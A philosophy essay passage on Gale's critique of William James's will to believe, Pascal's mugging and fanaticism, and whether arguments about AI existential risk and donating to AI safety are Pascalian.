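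John Stuart Mill offered a way to keep some of the benefits without breaking the duty. He thought that the evidence did not justify belief in an afterlife, but that a person may hope for one if it is possible for all he knows and the hope makes him happier or more useful. Hoping for something does not involve thinking it is true, so a person can hope without holding an unsupported belief. But a person who lives by a religious hope will pray, attend services and spend time with believers, which are the practices Pascal recommended for producing belief. Jordan calls this the problem of catching belief. Someone who accepts both Mill's advice and Gale's duty would have to take part in these practices while guarding against coming to believe.

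### Gale's later work on James

Gale returned to the subject in *The Divided Self of William James* (1999), where he attributes to James a much bolder view than the one in the 1896 essay. Gale (1999), in *The Willfulness of Belief*, the book's second chapter, sets it out as a syllogism:

1. We are always morally obligated to act so as to maximise desire-satisfaction.
2. Belief is a free action.
3. We are therefore always morally obligated to believe in whatever way maximises desire-satisfaction.

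The second premise includes the word "free" because nobody can be obligated to do what he is not free to do. Gale reads James as identifying belief with the will, and the will with the effort of keeping one's attention on an idea. On this view, belief is an intentional action because we can make that effort intentionally. Gale also published an article that year under nearly the same title, *William James and the willfulness of belief*.

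If James holds this view, he can answer the argument from personhood. He can say that people have a duty to induce an unsupported belief whenever it would satisfy more desires than the alternatives, and that damage to the believer's integrity counts against doing so only to the extent that it frustrates someone's desires. Gale and James would then disagree about whether ethics rests on satisfying desires or on respecting persons. But the syllogism's conclusion is broader than James's 1896 position, because it makes no exception for questions that evidence can settle. It could therefore oblige people to believe comforting falsehoods.

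Gale finds such an exception in James's doctrine of the will to believe. According to *The Freedom of Belief* (1999), the book's third chapter, the doctrine has several necessary conditions, including that evidence cannot determine whether the proposition is true and that believing it has desirable consequences. Gale applies the first condition to James's belief in free will. If any objection to James's theory of freedom is fatal, we can know that the theory is false, and the benefits of believing it are irrelevant. Likewise, a reader who accepts Gale's earlier argument that a necessarily existing God is impossible cannot use James's doctrine to justify believing in that God.

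Some readers add the further condition that believing the proposition must help to make it true. James's example is a mountain climber who must leap across a gap and is more likely to succeed if he is confident. "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself", James writes in a passage quoted in *Self-Verifying Beliefs (James)*. Jackman, in *Was William James an Evidentialist?*, attributes this condition to Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse and also refers to pages 113 to 114 of Gale's book. Aikin and Talisse, borrowing Gale's phrase "knowing self-induction", argue that a climber who knows his confidence will help has evidence that he will succeed. If they are right, his belief is supported, so Gale's duty does not apply to it.

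Henry Jackman rejects both the restriction and the argument about evidence. James wanted to justify religious faith, and it would be little comfort to learn that we may believe in God only if God's existence depends on our believing in him. Confidence may also improve the odds without making success likely. If it raises the climber's chance from 20 to 40 per cent, his evidence still favors falling. Jackman's points extend James's argument to more beliefs, but they also make it more vulnerable to Gale's objection, because the beliefs it permits lack adequate evidence.

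Jackman also denies that James believed in a duty to believe, a view he says Gale defends in the 1999 book. James did write in an anonymous 1875 review that a person who would benefit from belief in a supernatural order is "in duty bound" to it. When his friend Chauncey Wright challenged him, James withdrew the word and said he meant only that it is foolish not to believe if one is happier for it. Cheryl Misak thinks that Wright bullied him into abandoning his real opinion. But Jackman shows from Wright's letters that their fierce argument was probably about a different review, two days earlier, and that James readily gave up "duty". James later said that "The Right to Believe" would have been a better title for his famous essay.

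Jackman is persuasive about what happened in 1875, but this does not help James much against the argument from personhood, because a person has no right to do what he has an undefeated duty not to do. Jackman offers a more promising defence in *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* (1999), where he argues that concern for truth alone cannot tell us what to do when we are uncertain, because evidence does not fix how much risk of error to accept in return for a chance at truth. A cautious person and a bold one may both be responsible, so Gale cannot assume that the bold one has failed in a duty. This is a good defence of someone who finds a hypothesis plausible and commits to it early, but it is less help to someone who has to train himself to believe a hypothesis he does not find plausible.

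William Wainwright gives the believer a different sort of excuse. He places James in an old Christian tradition which holds that people can assess the evidence for God accurately only if they have the right moral and spiritual qualities. Someone who cultivates faith to see the evidence is still trying to have good reasons. Gale would probably not accept evidence of this kind. Thomas Senor, reviewing *On the Nature and Existence of God*, quotes his claim that a cognitive experience's evidential status "is not person-relative", and objects that seeing something gives me a reason for belief that you don't get from hearing me describe it. Senor is right about that, but seeing does not usually require believing first. A person who has spent years acquiring a belief may find confirmation whether or not the belief is true, so Wainwright's believer needs some way to tell whether the confirmation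 is genuine.

### The book's verdict

Gale concludes on page 387 of the 1991 edition of *On the Nature and Existence of God* that "faith would lack any rational justification" if the inductive arguments turned out no better than the arguments he has examined. He does not examine the inductive arguments, so his conclusion remains conditional. The preface to the 2016 edition quotes him as saying that "no definite conclusion can be drawn regarding the rationality of faith".

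Gale adds that followers of the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard would welcome the lack of a rational justification, because they reject any attempt to justify faith objectively. He sympathises with their view of faith, which he describes as "a subjective passion that outstrips our reason". His sympathy is surprising, since he thinks we have a duty not to give ourselves unsupported beliefs. The two positions are compatible if a person finds the passion in himself and does not cultivate it for its benefits. But a Kierkegaardian who has to struggle to keep his faith is doing something close to what Gale criticises in James.

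## Rival hypotheses in Pascal's mugging and arguments about AI risk

Many objections to Pascal's wager concern its infinite reward. Pascal's mugging is a similar puzzle with only finite rewards, so someone who rejects infinite rewards still has to answer it. The mugging dates from 2007, sixteen years after Gale's book, and Gale does not seem to have written about it. Hájek and Jackson discuss the wager and the mugging together but do not cite him. The comparison below is therefore with the kind of objection he raised, that the same reasoning supports countless rival hypotheses equally well.

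### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who claims to have magic powers and threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you give him five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. Even the far smaller 3^^^3 is three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, with more than seven trillion threes.

Yudkowsky was asking how an AI should assign probabilities. Under one proposal, Solomonoff induction, each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. But a short program can describe a gigantic number. The stranger can therefore raise the number of victims much faster than the probability of his story falls, and an AI that maximised expected utility would pay him. Yudkowsky says he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he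 had no solution.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal sees one chance in a thousand of getting back ten times the money, but when the mugger offers two thousand times as much, Pascal finds that promise much less credible. This is a sensible defence, since no offer is worth taking if its credibility falls faster than its size grows. The mugger then claims that he can magically provide any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely he is to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The rest is arithmetic:

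- The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal.
- The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days.
- The promise has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, so Pascal gains 99 days on average by paying.

Pascal hands over the wallet.

Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, let Pascal take back his answer. He now puts the chance of receiving *x* happy days at 1/(1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000)), so the expected reward is less than a millionth of a day whatever the mugger promises. The mugger then produces 2ˣ colleagues who all make the same promise, and Pascal needs a formula in which the probability falls faster as *x* grows. The mugger complains, with some justification, that Pascal is choosing his probabilities to get the answer he wants.

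### Fanaticism

Pascal could instead refuse to be swayed by very improbable rewards, however large. This would mean rejecting fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) also states a version for disasters, on which any given bad outcome is less bad than some tiny chance of an extreme disaster.

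Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor who can use $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research that has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this verdict is wrong, but thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

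In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) tell a story that shows why it is hard to avoid gambling on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so you accept every time. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

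You could accept this result, which is the fanatical answer. You could refuse one of the trades, passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or you could deny that a series of improvements has to end in something better than the starting point.

Refusing a trade is difficult to justify, even though it looks like the obvious choice. Suppose you refuse because you think ten billion happy years are already almost as good as any number could be. Now suppose a coin toss will give you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. By your reasoning, you should not accept one more second of misery on tails to raise the prize on heads to 10⁸⁰ years. Wilkinson adds that if further good counts for less as the total rises, which of two acts is better can depend on how much good there was in ancient Egypt, even though neither act affects it.

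Accepting fanaticism revives Pascal's argument, because if a large enough finite reward makes a tiny chance better than any sure thing, an infinite reward must too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that infinite rewards are impossible. If these descendants were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything they had looking for such a reward, even though they could build a utopia instead.

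### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan answer the mugger without ignoring tiny chances or changing expected utility theory. They point out that Pascal should also consider what might happen if he refuses. Another visitor might give him the same 1,000 quadrillion days because he kept his wallet. If this is as likely as the mugger keeping his word, the two possibilities cancel out. On their account, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to remote possibilities on only one side of the choice. They model their reply on the many-gods objection and refer to James Cargile and Ian Hacking.

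Yudkowsky had already considered this reply and doubted it. He thinks that rival gods easily defeat the original wager, because infinite rewards are all the same size and so cancel. Finite rewards cancel only if the probabilities match. Suppose there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that paying a mugger saves 10³⁰ lives, and some chance that paying him causes 10³⁰ deaths:

| Chance that paying saves 10³⁰ lives | Chance that paying costs 10³⁰ lives | Expected lives saved by paying |
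|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | −10⁹ |

If the two chances differ by a tenth, one side has a billion more expected lives than the other. The difference falls below one life only if the chances agree to within one part in ten billion, and they would have to agree even more closely if the mugger named a larger number.

Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to expect more from paying than from refusing. This claim resembles the premise that all the sidewalk-crack gods are equally probable, but having no reason to think one chance is larger is different from knowing that the chances are equal. Pascal can still set his expected gain to zero if he thinks any imbalance is as likely to favour refusing as paying. But the slightest evidence would change that result. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that the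 mugger's word is evidence, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

Hiller and Hasan respond that a being with vast powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. They are right, but this reduces the imbalance without removing it. If the request makes the powers a tenth as likely, the billion expected lives in the third row fall to a hundred million. Hiller and Hasan concede that Pascal should perhaps pay if the totals on the two sides differ.

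Gale's lottery argument would work better against Pascal's mugging than against Pascal's wager, if it applied. An infinitesimal chance of a finite reward is worth less than any ordinary cost, so nobody would need to compare infinities. But the argument needs infinitely many equally probable muggers, and it is hard to treat the one who has spoken as no more probable than the rest.

On this reply, people still have reason to attend to ordinary small risks. If Pascal steps back from the mugger, he lowers the chance that the mugger knocks him out, and no equal and opposite chance offsets this. Hiller and Hasan think some of the tiny risks to humanity's long-term future do have matching rival hypotheses, but their argument applies only to those risks.

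### Whether AI risk is Pascalian

Hájek and Jackson cite Derek Leben, who used Pascal's reasoning in 2020 to argue that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because there is a chance of infinite loss. Rival hypotheses are a serious problem for this argument. If AI could cause an infinite loss, it could perhaps also prevent one by averting some other catastrophe, in which case both developing and abandoning it carry a chance of infinite loss.

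Critics more often make the comparison to dismiss the concern. The usual answer is that the probabilities are not tiny. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that he is making a Pascal's-wager argument and puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly 10%. The report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI systems by 2070 above 10%.

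The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes an informal survey of people who work in AI safety. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction in the next decade included 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a figure like one in a sextillion and then argued that the stakes made up for it. Even 10% is about a quadrillion times the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger of keeping his promise.

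These figures show that the people who give them are not reasoning like Pascal, but the figures may still be wrong. People who think the risk negligible seldom take jobs in AI safety, so a survey of people who work in the field will produce high numbers. The answers also range from 10% to 99%, which suggests that the respondents have no common method. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* reaches its figure by assigning probabilities to a chain of premises, and acknowledges that this method may introduce biases. It also notes that the figure is too low because it leaves out catastrophes that could happen without all of the premises being true.

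*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the complaint about missing evidence by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to rely on rough and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason not to wait for precise probabilities. But the engineers could examine earlier flights of the same kind of shuttle, and there is no record of earlier encounters with AI more capable than humans.

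A sceptic might therefore refuse to give a single number. Hájek has argued that Pascal's wager fails for someone whose probability for God's existence is a range that includes zero. The corresponding position on AI would be a range from, say, one in a thousand to one in five. But even a one in a thousand chance is large enough to justify ordinary caution when everyone alive could die. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for precautions if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. To treat AI risk like Pascal's mugging, a sceptic needs a reason to think the probability is minute, and the unreliability of other people's estimates isn't such a reason.

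### One person's chance of making a difference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that both sides are discussing the wrong probability, that of an AI catastrophe (informally, "p(doom)"). He says that whether something is a mugging depends instead on the probability that your own action changes the outcome. One reader objected in a comment on Thornley's post that sceptics about donating to AI safety already have this second probability in mind.

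The risk of a catastrophe can be far larger than the chance that one donor prevents it. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a donor who gives $1 million to AI safety has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, her donation would save 800 lives in expectation. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents a child's death for about $3,710. At that price, $1 million would save about 270 children. The AI donation has the higher expected value, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The donor therefore faces much the same choice as in Wilkinson's example, even though the risk of catastrophe is large.

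She can choose the AI donation without being a fanatic. One in ten million is a billion times the chance in Bostrom's story, so she might act on the larger chance and reject the smaller. But she would then have to explain at what probability she stops, which is the difficulty the devil's trades illustrate. Thornley thinks a person's chance of averting catastrophe isn't that small because, according to an AI-generated abstract of his post, individuals can be fairly close to the laboratory executives and policymakers who make the important decisions.

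If she ignored all chances below one in a million, she would choose malaria. But people can divide a large chance into small ones. If 100,000 donors each had a separate one-in-ten-million chance of being the one who prevents the catastrophe, each would follow this rule and give elsewhere, and together they would give up a 1% chance of saving everyone. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that even if discounting small probabilities protects us from the mugging, it does not defeat the case for trying to improve the distant future.

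Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny chances by arguing that we live only once, so we don't make enough gambles for the long-run average to matter. Wilkinson replies that in moral decisions the gambles of countless people add up, and that even very unlikely ones will succeed for someone. This reply works better for donors who back many unrelated projects than for donors to AI safety, who are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe and may all fail together.

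A rival hypothesis here too is that safety research might make AI more dangerous, for example by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. If the donor's chance of causing a catastrophe were nine-tenths of her chance of preventing one, her 800 expected lives would fall to 80, and fighting malaria would be the better choice. People can investigate this hypothesis, unlike the one about a visitor who rewards Pascal for keeping his wallet. They can look at what earlier safety research led to and choose projects that are less likely to backfire.

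Researchers can also investigate the probability of catastrophe by testing AI systems, and the results may give the donor good reason to stop giving. In Pascal's calculation, by contrast, evidence against God makes no difference unless it lowers the probability to zero or an infinitesimal.

Gale's objection to James does not apply to the donor, because she does not have to make herself believe anything. She can give money while thinking catastrophe is unlikely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Jackson makes a similar point about religion in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*. If wagering means acting as if God exists, it is rational to wager for practical reasons, but it may not be rational to believe for practical reasons. Gale's objection would apply to an AI safety researcher who talked himself into expecting disaster because the belief made him work harder.
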